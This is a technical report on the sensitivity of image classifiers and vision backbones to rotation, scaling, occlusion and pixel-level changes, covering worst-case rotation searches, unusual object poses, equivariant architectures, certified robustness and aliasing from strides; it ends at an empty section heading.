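# Sensitivity of image classifiers and part-matching models to rotation, scaling, occlusion and local noise

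## What it means for a classifier to be sensitive

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, are learned from large collections of pictures. The usual test is ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test photographs it labels correctly.

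That figure describes the photographs as they stand. It doesn't measure what happens when the camera is tilted by ten degrees or a branch crosses in front of the bird. A classifier is sensitive to such a change if its answer changes although the object has stayed the same. This report considers four changes: rotation, scaling, occlusion (something else in the picture hides part of the object) and local noise, which alters a small region of pixels. The extreme form of local noise is the adversarial patch, a small visible region with pixels optimised to change the classifier's answer.

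### From pixels to a label

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a grid of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, is still a common reference model. Most of the network is its backbone, which turns an image into features before the network makes a decision. The backbone is convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small windows of weights, often 3 by 3, across the grid and computes a weighted sum at each position. Some layers move the window two steps at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the grid's width and height. The grid shrinks from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side, while the list of numbers at each position grows to 2,048.

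The result is the feature map, a coarse 7 by 7 grid. Each of its 49 cells holds a feature vector of 2,048 numbers. Global average pooling averages the 49 vectors into one, and a last layer turns that vector into 1,000 class scores. The class with the highest score is the predicted label.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer. The model cuts an image into square patches (196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image), turns each patch into a vector and adds a learned "position embedding" that marks where the patch came from. It also adds a vector called the class token, which belongs to no patch. Each layer then applies attention, which recomputes every vector as a weighted sum over all the vectors, with weights that depend on how well each pair matches. After the last layer, the class token represents the whole image,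 and a simple layer converts it into class scores. *DINOv3* (2025) tests its backbone this way, training only a linear classifier on the class token and keeping the backbone frozen. The output patch vectors also form a feature map.

How much of the image lies behind one cell? The region that can influence it is the cell's receptive field. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a tiny example: put one 2 by 2 window on top of another, and a single output depends on nine input values, a 3 by 3 square. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the width $r$ of the field in a plain stack of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has window width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$:

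$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

In ResNet-50, each cell of the final feature map has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, and neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart. The image is only 224 pixels wide, so every cell, even one in a corner, can depend on every pixel, not just those in its own 32-pixel square.

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field have many more paths to its output than pixels at the edge, and that influence falls off roughly along a bell curve. In the paper's analysis, the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field, which includes every pixel that can affect the output, grows in proportion to the number of layers. One network had a theoretical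 field 505 pixels across, but the region with substantial influence was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after.

Transformers have no such built-in falloff. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that even in the lowest layers, some attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) attended to most of the image, though others stayed local.

### What each disturbance does to the pixels

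Rotation by an angle $\theta$ moves the pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta).$$

Rotation moves pixels to positions that mostly fall between the points of the pixel grid, so software computes each new pixel by blending its nearest neighbours, which slightly blurs fine detail. The corners of the picture leave the frame and empty wedges appear. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), a standard study of rotations and shifts, fills the wedges with black. Scaling by a factor $s$ moves $(u, v)$ to $(su, sv)$ and needs the same blending. Enlarging the picture pushes its borders out of view, while shrinking it leaves a margin to fill and permanently loses detail.

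Occlusion and local noise move nothing. Both replace pixels, and one formula covers them:

$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot c$$

Here $x$ is the image, $m$ is a mask that equals 1 on the covered region and 0 elsewhere, $c$ is the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The colours of a branch or a parked car don't depend on the classifier, but an attacker chooses $c$ to do the most damage. A 50 by 50 pixel square covers about 5% of a 224 by 224 image in both cases, so the covered area alone is a poor guide to the harm.

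### Average case, worst case and consistency

Let $f(x)$ be the label the classifier gives image $x$, $y$ the correct label, and $T$ a set of allowed disturbances, such as all rotations up to 30°. The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

$$\text{average-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in T}\;\mathbf{1}[f(t(x)) = y]$$

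$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\min_{t\in T}\;\mathbf{1}[f(t(x)) = y]$$

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{t,t'\in T}\;\mathbf{1}[f(t(x)) = f(t'(x))]$$

Average-case accuracy is a classifier's accuracy when disturbances are chosen at random. Worst-case accuracy is the fraction of images it classifies correctly under every disturbance in the set. Consistency measures how often its prediction stays the same when an image is disturbed, regardless of whether the prediction is correct.

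Two classifiers can be equally accurate on rotated images but differ in how their errors are spread across photographs. In an invented example, ten photographs are each shown at five angles (−20°, −10°, 0°, 10° and 20°), giving fifty pictures. Classifier A labels 42 correctly, and its eight errors fall on eight different photographs, one tilted view each. Classifier B also labels 42 correctly, but all its errors fall on two photographs. It labels both correctly when they are upright and gives each the same wrong label at all four tilted angles.

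| | Upright accuracy | Average-case accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 84% | 20% | 74% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 84% | 80% | 94% |

A and B have the same upright and average-case accuracy. But an adversary who can choose among the five angles can fool A on eight photographs out of ten, and B on only two. The consistency column shows how often a classifier gives the same answer at two of the five angles, drawn independently. If one of a photograph's five answers differs from the other four, the two drawn answers agree 17 times in 25, and if all five are the same, they always agree.

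Real networks can behave much like A. Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 correctly labelled 76.0% of unmodified ImageNet images and 67.9% after a random rotation of up to 30°. When they tested each image at 31 angles and counted it as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at every angle, accuracy was 45.0%.

Worst-case accuracy depends on the set of disturbances tested. Adding an angle to the set can lower it but never raise it, so worst-case accuracy measured at 31 angles is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy over the full range they span. The better measure depends on the use. Average-case accuracy suits a phone app that identifies a flower from one snapshot. If a single wrong reading can do harm, worst-case accuracy is closer to what matters for a camera that views the same road sign from a hundred angles as a car drives past, even when no one is trying to fool the classifier.

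Consistency can also mislead, because a classifier that labels every image "dog" scores 100%. Its definition varies slightly between papers. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) compares two randomly shifted copies of an image, as in the formula above, while *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) compares a shifted copy with the original.

Shifman and Weiss also test whether shifting an image changes its nearest neighbour, judged by feature vectors, among 1,300 images of the same class. For DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, a random one-pixel shift left the label unchanged 97.6% of the time but left the nearest neighbour unchanged only 84.8% of the time. So an image's features can change a good deal without changing its label. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure changes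 in the features directly, for instance by the largest angle between the feature vectors of any two disturbed copies of an image. For blur, compression and similar edits, they found that accuracy falls roughly linearly as the feature vectors spread further apart.

### Invariance and equivariance

A function is invariant to a transformation $t$ if applying $t$ to the input leaves the output unchanged: $f(t(x)) = f(x)$. It is equivariant if applying $t$ to the input transforms the output in the same way: $F(t(x)) = t(F(x))$, where $F(x)$ is the feature map. A good bird classifier should be invariant to shifts, since a bird's position in the image does not change its species. Its backbone only needs to be equivariant, so that if the bird moves right, its features move right too.

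Convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same weights at every position. Average pooling then turns this equivariance into invariance, because an average does not depend on which cell held which vector. The basic approach is sound, although strides disrupt the invariance for small shifts, as Zhang showed.

Averaging feature vectors over positions can offset a change in where they occur, but it cannot undo rotation, which also changes the vectors themselves. A window of weights that responds strongly to a vertical edge responds weakly to the same edge after a quarter turn. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) tested rotation directly and found that all its networks, including those redesigned around average pooling, lost accuracy steadily as the angle increased from 0° to 20°. Scaling causes the same problem, since a beak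 drawn twice as large no longer fits the same small window.

A network therefore learns whatever stability it has under rotation mostly from its training images. A vision transformer has to learn even how to handle shifts, because attention has no built-in notion of neighbouring positions. *What DINO saw* (2026) shows how uneven this learning can be. The researchers transformed an image, ran it through the backbone, undid the transformation on the feature map, and used a simple trained layer to mark out the objects. With DINOv2, the overlap between predicted and true regions (1 is perfect) was 0.762 on untouched images, 0.760 after a shift that wraps around the image's edges, and 0.456 after a quarter turn.

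In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) compared the features that several transformer backbones, including DINOv2, produce for upright and rotated versions of letters and other written characters. The features stayed similar up to about 30° of rotation. Beyond that, their similarity fell, most steeply in DINOv2. The images were black strokes on a white background, so the results may differ for photographs.

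A classifier probably cannot be exactly invariant to rotation on ordinary photographs. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a method that first predicts an image's orientation and then turns the image to a standard position. This method still leaves some error because rotation pushes corner pixels out of view, and the missing pixels can change the prediction. More invariance is also not always better, since a digit classifier that ignored rotation altogether could not tell a 6 from a 9.

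### Small to the eye, large in pixels

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, long defined "slightly" by pixel distance. The altered image $x'$ had to satisfy $\|x - x'\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ combines the pixel differences in one of several ways and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit. A common choice caps the change in any single pixel at a few brightness steps out of 255. Engstrom and colleagues point out that images close in pixel distance look alike, but that images can also look alike when their pixel distance is large.

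When an image is rotated by an angle $\theta$ about its centre, a pixel at distance $d$ from the centre moves by $2d\sin(\theta/2)$. For a 5° rotation of a 224-pixel square image, that is almost 10 pixels at the middle of an edge and nearly 14 in the corners. If the image shows a shirt with vertical black and white stripes, each 5 pixels wide, the rotation shifts the pattern sideways by one full stripe about 57 pixels above the centre. Black pixels there become white and white ones black, so the two images differ there as much as possible when compared pixel by pixel, although a person still sees a striped shirt, slightly tilted.

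People judge a picture by its shapes and their relative positions, which a rotation preserves. Pixel distance compares the values at each grid position before and after a change. A rotation can be described by a single angle, yet it alters a huge number of pixels. A patch leaves most of the image unchanged, though describing it may take thousands of freely chosen numbers. A limit on pixel distance tight enough to keep noise invisible would exclude both rotations and patches.

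Part-matching models use the same kind of backbone as ordinary classifiers, but they compare the feature vectors in the cells of the feature map with stored vectors for parts, such as a wing bar or a beak, and compute the class scores from the similarities. People expected them to be less sensitive to image changes than ordinary classifiers, because a part can match in any cell and the beak can still match if the wing is hidden. Both expected advantages depend on the backbone giving a part nearly the same vector after the image changes.

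## Small rotations and unusual poses

Convolution handles shifts but not rotation. For example, a 3 by 3 window with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column gives a large sum wherever a dark area meets a brighter one to its right. If the image patch under the window has pixels of 1 in its right column and 0 elsewhere, the sum is 3. Rotating the patch a quarter turn clockwise moves the bright column to the bottom row, and the sum drops to 0. Another window may respond to the rotated edge, but only if training produced one.

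The general rule takes one line. Write $R$ for a rotation, $x$ for the image, $w$ for a window and $*$ for sliding the window across the image:

$$(Rx) * w = R\,\big(x * (R^{-1}w)\big)$$

Convolving a tilted image with a window gives the same numbers, rearranged, as convolving the upright image with the window tilted the other way. This is exact for quarter turns and approximate for other angles, because rotating by other angles blends neighboring pixels. The same holds at each later layer, so tilting a photo by 20° has roughly the same effect as leaving the photo alone and turning every window in the network by −20°.

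Training could supply the missing orientations, but standard data augmentation does little to add them. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) describes standard practice as random crops and horizontal flips, neither of which rotates the image. The network therefore learns about tilted objects only from photographs that already show them.

### Searching for the worst small rotation

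Fawzi and Frossard noticed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts could change the predictions of networks trained on two small-image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels). Engstrom and colleagues studied the problem systematically and added ImageNet, where they tested a ResNet-50. They rotated each image $x$ by an angle $\theta$, using the rotation formula given earlier, and then shifted it by $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels to produce the image $T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta)$.

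They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image's width: 3 pixels on the small datasets and 24 on ImageNet, with images 299 pixels wide. Within those limits they looked for the setting that did the most damage, measured by the network's loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as the class scores move away from the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\, y\big)$$

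They searched for damaging rotations and shifts in three ways. Gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which requires access to the network's weights. Grid search tries 31 angles with 5 horizontal and 5 vertical shifts, or 775 combinations. Worst-of-$k$ search tries $k$ random combinations, usually 10, and keeps the most damaging. Grid search and worst-of-$k$ need only the network's outputs.

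| Accuracy of standard networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

The gradient row is unexpected because gradient search is the standard, reliable way to find harmful pixel noise too faint to see. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps over rotations and shifts lowered accuracy no more than a single random draw, and ten random draws lowered it far more. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual images and found many low local peaks. A search that only climbs stops at the first one it reaches. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but wide flat stretches, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.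 A rotation and shift have only three adjustable numbers, while pixel noise has one for every pixel value in the image, which nearly always gives a climbing search some way up.

The angles that cause errors on a given ImageNet photo are scattered in the same way, rather than forming one block beyond some threshold, so a network can be right at 12°, wrong at 14° and right again at 17°. Most photos caused errors at only a few settings on the grid, but a sizeable minority did so at a fifth or more of them.

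Rotation lowers accuracy even when it doesn't push the part that identifies the object out of the frame. The researchers put the images on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the padded images. Grid search still reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy from 73.6% to 15.4%.

### What training and voting recovered

The obvious remedy is to augment the training data by randomly rotating and shifting images within the same limits. On the small datasets, this raised accuracy under grid search from 26% to 96% on MNIST and from 3% to 59% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unmodified photos by ten points.

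Random augmentation trains a network to be right at most angles, while worst-of-10 training targets the angles where it still fails. Each time a training image comes up, the procedure makes ten random versions of it, runs the network on all ten and trains it only on the version with the highest loss. Training takes about six times as long as a result. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't change training. At test time, the classifier makes several copies of the image, each with a further random rotation of up to 15° and a shift of up to 5%, and returns the most common answer. If the damaging angles are isolated, most of the copies fall on harmless ones.

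| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Unmodified | Unmodified, with voting | Grid search | Grid search, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 72.4% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Worst-of-10 training produced most of the improvement and did not lower accuracy on unmodified photos. Combined with voting, it brought the best networks to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet under grid search. The ImageNet figure was still 20 points below accuracy on unmodified photos. Voting alone helped little, and on the standard MNIST network it lowered accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 18.8%.

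The networks also adapted partly to the way the corners of rotated images were filled. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black corners scored 59.9% under a grid search that used black corners, but 40.6% under one that filled them by mirroring the image at its border.

### Turning the object instead of the picture

Tilting a photo leaves the same surfaces visible, but a bus lying on its side or a chair photographed from below shows surfaces that ordinary photographs rarely include and that no operation on a flat training image can generate. Abbas and Deny (2022) measured how such poses affect recognition in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They chose 17 objects, including a fire engine, a forklift and a rocking chair, that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when upright. They turned a 3D model of each object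 through a full circle in steps of 2°, about several axes and against three backgrounds, and tested 38 networks on the resulting 27,540 images.

On unusual poses, accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points on average. The smallest drop, 14.5 points, was for an EfficientNet trained on about 300 million images, and the largest was 45.5 points. Architecture and the choice between training with and without labels made little difference. The amount of training data mattered a good deal, although the largest dataset, 3.6 billion Instagram images, didn't give the best result.

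All networks did worst when the object had turned by about 90° out of the image plane, and accuracy partly recovered towards 180°. This may be because an upside-down jeep still has a long horizontal outline, while a jeep standing on its nose has a shape more typical of other objects. The errors fit this explanation, since the best network labelled a cannon at 90° as a harp or a guillotine.

Abbas and Deny also compared rotating only the object in the image plane, with the background kept upright, to rotating the whole image. Weaker networks were more accurate when the background stayed upright, which suggests that they relied partly on it. The strongest networks were more accurate when the whole image was rotated. The EfficientNets had been trained on rotated images and were very robust to whole-image rotation, but they still lost accuracy when only the object was rotated. The training augmentation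 had therefore helped much less with rotated objects than with rotated images.

Unusual poses also reduce accuracy further when combined with other changes. When the researchers both rotated and shrank an object, they could predict most networks' accuracy by multiplying the accuracy under rotation alone by the accuracy under shrinking alone. A network that gets 80% right after one change and 70% after the other would get about 56% right after both. If this rule extends to further changes, a classifier with modest losses on each can fail most of the time when several occur at once.

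The 29.5-point drop applies to strange poses, not everyday photography. On about 10,000 frames from videos that people made while walking around real objects, which usually don't show the objects upside down, accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photos.

Some poses hide the features that identify an object, and a person would miss those objects too. Comparing networks with people therefore helps show how much of the loss is due to the network. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested both on 147 images of 51 objects, with two labels to choose from each time, so guessing scores 50%. With unlimited time, people scored 98.9% on unusual poses. Five strong vision networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on unusual poses. The comparison is biased against the networks,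 since the researchers chose 45 of the 96 unusual poses because an EfficientNet had failed on them. On the other 51, the five networks still scored only 80.0%.

People needed time to identify objects in unusual poses reliably. When the image appeared for 40 milliseconds and a noise pattern followed, their accuracy fell to 69.8%, about the same as the networks', but they made different mistakes. All the networks labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people identified it correctly from its overall shape, even at a glance.

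Ollikka and colleagues also tested models that take both images and text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, which is close to the human figure. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Gemini's score shows that the gap is not a fixed property of neural networks, but the reason it closed is unknown because Google's training data and methods are not public. A model given the two labels can also test each one against the image, which an ordinary classifier can't do.

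### Rotation in current backbones

Many current classifiers train only a small layer on top of features from a large pretrained transformer, so much of their stability depends on the stability of those features. Qiu and colleagues measured feature stability by comparing the feature vectors of upright and rotated characters using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. SigLIP and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL kept fairly high similarity at large rotation angles, unlike DINOv2. Similarity fell steadily as the rotation angle grew for printed and handwritten English letters, but for many rarer scripts it fell and then rose again.

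Rotating or flipping images also lowers DINOv2's performance on tasks. Its score for marking out objects fell from 0.762 to 0.456 with a quarter turn, as the previous section reported, and to 0.476 with an upside-down mirror image. *What DINO saw* largely rules out position embeddings as the cause. When a copy of DINOv2 was retrained without any position signal, a quarter turn lowered its score from 0.757 to 0.436, a slightly larger drop than the original's.

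A transformer without position signals treats its patches as an unordered set. A quarter turn of a square image moves each patch to a new place and rotates its contents. The move can't affect this model, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the rotated contents. The layer that converts each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into a vector has fixed weights, like a convolutional window, and has the same difficulty with rotated patterns.

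Newer backbones look better on related tests, though the tests differ. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3's features were the most robust to changes in viewpoint on an object, followed by DINOv2's. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* tested models layer by layer on a task from psychology, deciding whether two pictures show the same object rotated. On photorealistic scenes, early and middle layers carried the needed information in every model family, but most models had lost it by the final layers. DINOv3 was the exception. This loss matters for classifiers because they normally take their features from the end of the network.

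Rotated photos also reach models by accident. Many phones store an upright portrait shot as a sideways image and attach a tag telling software how to turn it. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, checked five current models that reconstruct 3D scenes from sets of photos and found that the official loading code for four of them ignored the tag. In one standard benchmark, the camera had wrongly tagged all 34 sideways photos as upright. Shi and Gong then turned three photos in each set of twelve sideways. Depth Anything 3's camera-position score fell by 0.36 from 0.88, while VGGT-Ω's fell by 0.03 from 0.96. The models' confidence scores were weak indicators of rotation. Depth Anything 3 gave a rotated photo lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in 70% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. These models are not classifiers, but a classifier that reads the raw pixels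 is exposed to the same problem because it arises before the photo reaches any model.

### Recognising an object and naming its rotation

Much of the recent work on rotation tests whether a model can tell how far an image has been rotated, which is a separate ability from recognising a rotated object. The two can conflict. If a backbone gave exactly the same features for a cup at every angle, it would recognise the cup equally well at each one, but its features would not reveal the angle.

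*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the angle of photographs turned counter-clockwise by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. On a set of 50 photos, people were right at least 97% of the time at every angle. GPT-5 was right on all the upright photos, 81% of the upside-down ones, 41% of those at 90° and 59% of those at 270°. It could mostly tell that a photo was on its side, but not which side. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on rotated photos taught it to identify upside-down ones, but as training continued, its accuracy at 90° rose when its accuracy at 270° fell, and vice versa.

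Google's models have scored much higher at recognising rotated objects than at identifying the rotation itself. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 96.6% in Ollikka and colleagues' recognition test. A year later, its successor Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the rotation in RotBench for 50% of photos at 90° and 40% at 270°. The comparison is loose because the model versions and pictures differ, but a low RotBench score is not evidence that a model fails to recognise rotated objects.

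Other studies found the same weakness with angles. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models averaged 84.2% at detecting whether an object had rotated, but only 37.1% and 39.2% on two questions about how far. Guessing on those two questions gives 33.3%, and people scored about 90%. The nine models in *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) did poorly at predicting what a picture would show after a half turn.

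In their second experiment, Qiu and colleagues showed a model two images and asked whether rotating one could give the other. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5% of photographs, 92.3% of sketches and 75.6% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 92.7% on photographs to 76.9% on the characters. Most errors were answers of "no" when the correct answer was "yes". With photographs, a model can answer by recognising the same dog in both images, but an unfamiliar character has no name it can use, so it has to compare the shapes.

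### Turning the picture back, or building rotation in

If a model does best on upright photos, one can turn each photo upright first. Shi and Gong tried two released orientation classifiers, which corrected 95% to 100% of the rotated photos. The classifiers also turned 3% to 5% of the photos that were already upright, which made all five 3D models worse on sets with no rotated photos. A network that estimates the direction of gravity left all 407 upright photos alone and corrected 97% of the photos that the researchers had turned sideways, but only 15% of the upside-down ones.

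To improve GPT-4o's accuracy at naming a photo's rotation, Niu and colleagues turned the photo by each of the four angles, asked GPT-4o to name the rotation each time, subtracted the angle they had added and took the majority answer. One of the four copies is always upright and one is upside down, and GPT-4o names those two rotations well. Its accuracy at 270° rose from 21% to 86%, with four times the computation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) presents a method that searches at test time for the version of an image that large pretrained models score as most typical. The method needs no retraining and extends to changes of viewpoint and lighting.

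The alternative is to build rotation handling into the network. Cohen and Welling introduced the best-known family of such networks, group-equivariant networks, in 2016. For quarter turns, the network applies the edge window described above in four orientations, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. On the piece of image with the bright right column, the four sums are 3, 0, −3 and 0. After a quarter turn of the piece, they are 0, 3, 0 and −3. The sums have shifted by one place, so the layer is equivariant, and their maximum is still 3, so the maximum is invariant. Later layers keep the four versions side by side and combine them in a way that preserves the cycle.

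Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, extend equivariance to transformers for fixed sets of rotations and reflections. In preliminary tests on aerial images, which have no natural "up", equivariance could raise accuracy when training data was scarce and the models compared had equal numbers of weights. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) also develops an equivariant transformer and analyses how far the finished network departs from exact equivariance.

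In *S2P-Net*, Heruth (2026) builds a small classifier for machine parts in four steps, using a design that covers every angle at once.

1. Resample the image in polar coordinates, so that each row holds the pixels on one circle around the centre. There are 64 circles with 128 points each. Turning the image by $\phi$ now just slides every row sideways: $\tilde I_\phi(r,\theta) = \tilde I(r, \theta-\phi)$, where $r$ is the radius and $\theta$ the position on the circle.
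2. Apply a Fourier transform to each row, which rewrites it as a sum of waves. The coefficient $\mathcal{F}(r,k)$ records the strength and the starting point of the wave that repeats $k$ times around the circle.
3. Keep the strength $|\mathcal{F}(r,k)|$ and drop the starting point.
4. For each of the 32 lowest values of $k$, take the average and the maximum over all circles. Feed the resulting 64 numbers to a small trained classifier.

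The proof of invariance is short. Sliding a row by $\phi$ multiplies each coefficient by a complex number of length 1:

$$\mathcal{F}_\phi(r,k) = \int_0^{2\pi} \tilde I(r,\theta-\phi)\,e^{-ik\theta}\,d\theta = e^{-ik\phi}\,\mathcal{F}(r,k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad |\mathcal{F}_\phi(r,k)| = |\mathcal{F}(r,k)|.$$

On a pixel grid, the result is exact only for rotations by a whole number of steps between the 128 points, and blending adds a small error at other angles.

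Heruth trained S2P-Net and an ordinary convolutional network on three upright images for each of four parts. S2P-Net averaged 71.2% accuracy over twelve test angles and hardly varied between them, while the ordinary network averaged 60.0% and fell to 19.1% at 180°. With more images and random rotations in training, both reached 100% at every angle. The whole dataset has 80 images, so these results only illustrate the principle.

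This kind of invariance also has drawbacks. Step 3 drops the starting point for each circle separately, so rotating only the inner half of a picture would leave the features unchanged, even though the object might look quite different. The object must also be at the centre of the image. Heruth found the design more sensitive to occlusion than the ordinary network, since hidden pixels on a circle affect every wave on it.

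### What a proof about rotation can cover

A grid search does not test the settings between its grid points, so a network can pass at 12° and 14° and still fail at 13°. Certified robustness requires a proof that no angle in a stated range changes the label the network gives a particular image.

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the value of each pixel as an image rotates. Over a short interval of angles, the value traces a curve, which DeepG encloses between two straight lines. A verifier carries these bounds through the network layer by layer to get a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the others. If the lower bound exceeds every upper bound, no angle in the interval can change the predicted class. The bounds get looser with every layer and with wider intervals, so the method must split a range of angles into many slices and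 suits small networks best.

TSS, from Li, Weber and colleagues in 2021, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the majority answer. A theorem guarantees that this answer stays the same for any image within a certain pixel distance. TSS then samples closely spaced angles and computes the maximum pixel distance between the image at any angle in between and the image at the nearest sampled angle. If the majority answer is correct at every sampled angle and the guaranteed distance always exceeds this maximum, the answer is proven correct for the whole range of angles. The proof applies to the voting classifier, not the original network, and holds with a chosen high probability rather than certainty because the number of votes is finite. The method doesn't depend on the network's inner layers, so it extends to ImageNet-sized models.

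A failed proof doesn't mean that a damaging angle exists, because the limits may be too loose. A successful proof covers only rotation as defined by one formula, with one way of blending pixels and filling corners. It doesn't cover a camera that tilts and blurs the picture at the same time. Unusual poses are even harder to cover, because both methods must calculate how each pixel changes with the angle, and an object that turns out of the image plane reveals surfaces missing from the original photo.

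## One-pixel shifts and changes of scale

Image classifiers often change their prediction when a photo is shifted sideways by one pixel. The main cause is stride, which makes a layer compute only every second value. Without stride, convolution followed by average pooling is invariant to shifts, though not to rotation.

### What a stride throws away

Max-pooling is a common layer that replaces each window of values with the largest one. In a small example, Zhang applies it with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 to a row of eight values, whose two ends are joined so that no values are lost at the edges.

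| | Row | After max-pooling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0.5 |
| Shifted by one | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 |

The two rows contain the same pattern, but the average has doubled, and the last layer of a classifier receives this kind of average.

The layer can be split into two steps, and the difference arises in the second. The first step takes the maximum at every position, which turns the original row into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. If the row shifts, this list shifts with it. The second step, the stride, keeps every second value. It keeps 0 1 0 1 from the original row, but after the shift it keeps the values it skipped before, 1 1 1 1.

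Signal engineers call this aliasing, the same effect that makes wheels in films seem to spin backwards. By the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if there are at least two for each repeat of its fastest variation. The longer list has variation that repeats every two positions but is sampled only once every two positions, so the result depends on where the samples fall.

The strides of a network's layers multiply, so adjacent cells in ResNet-50's final feature map are 32 pixels apart. Exact invariance therefore holds at best for shifts by multiples of 32 in both directions, or one shift in 1,024. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give a figure of one in 3,600 for InceptionResNetV2.

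They also worked out when a network with strides would still be safe. Let $r(x)$ be the response of a feature detector at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that the stride keeps. Suppose a fixed function $B$ lets us rebuild every response from the kept ones: $r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$. Then

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

where $K$ is the same for every $i$. Shifting the image doesn't change the sum on the left, so the sum over the kept positions can't change either. A detector that responds over a broad area can meet this condition. One that responds only when a part sits exactly at the centre of its receptive field can't, because with a stride of 2 it registers the part at even positions and misses it at odd ones.

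### How often the answer changes

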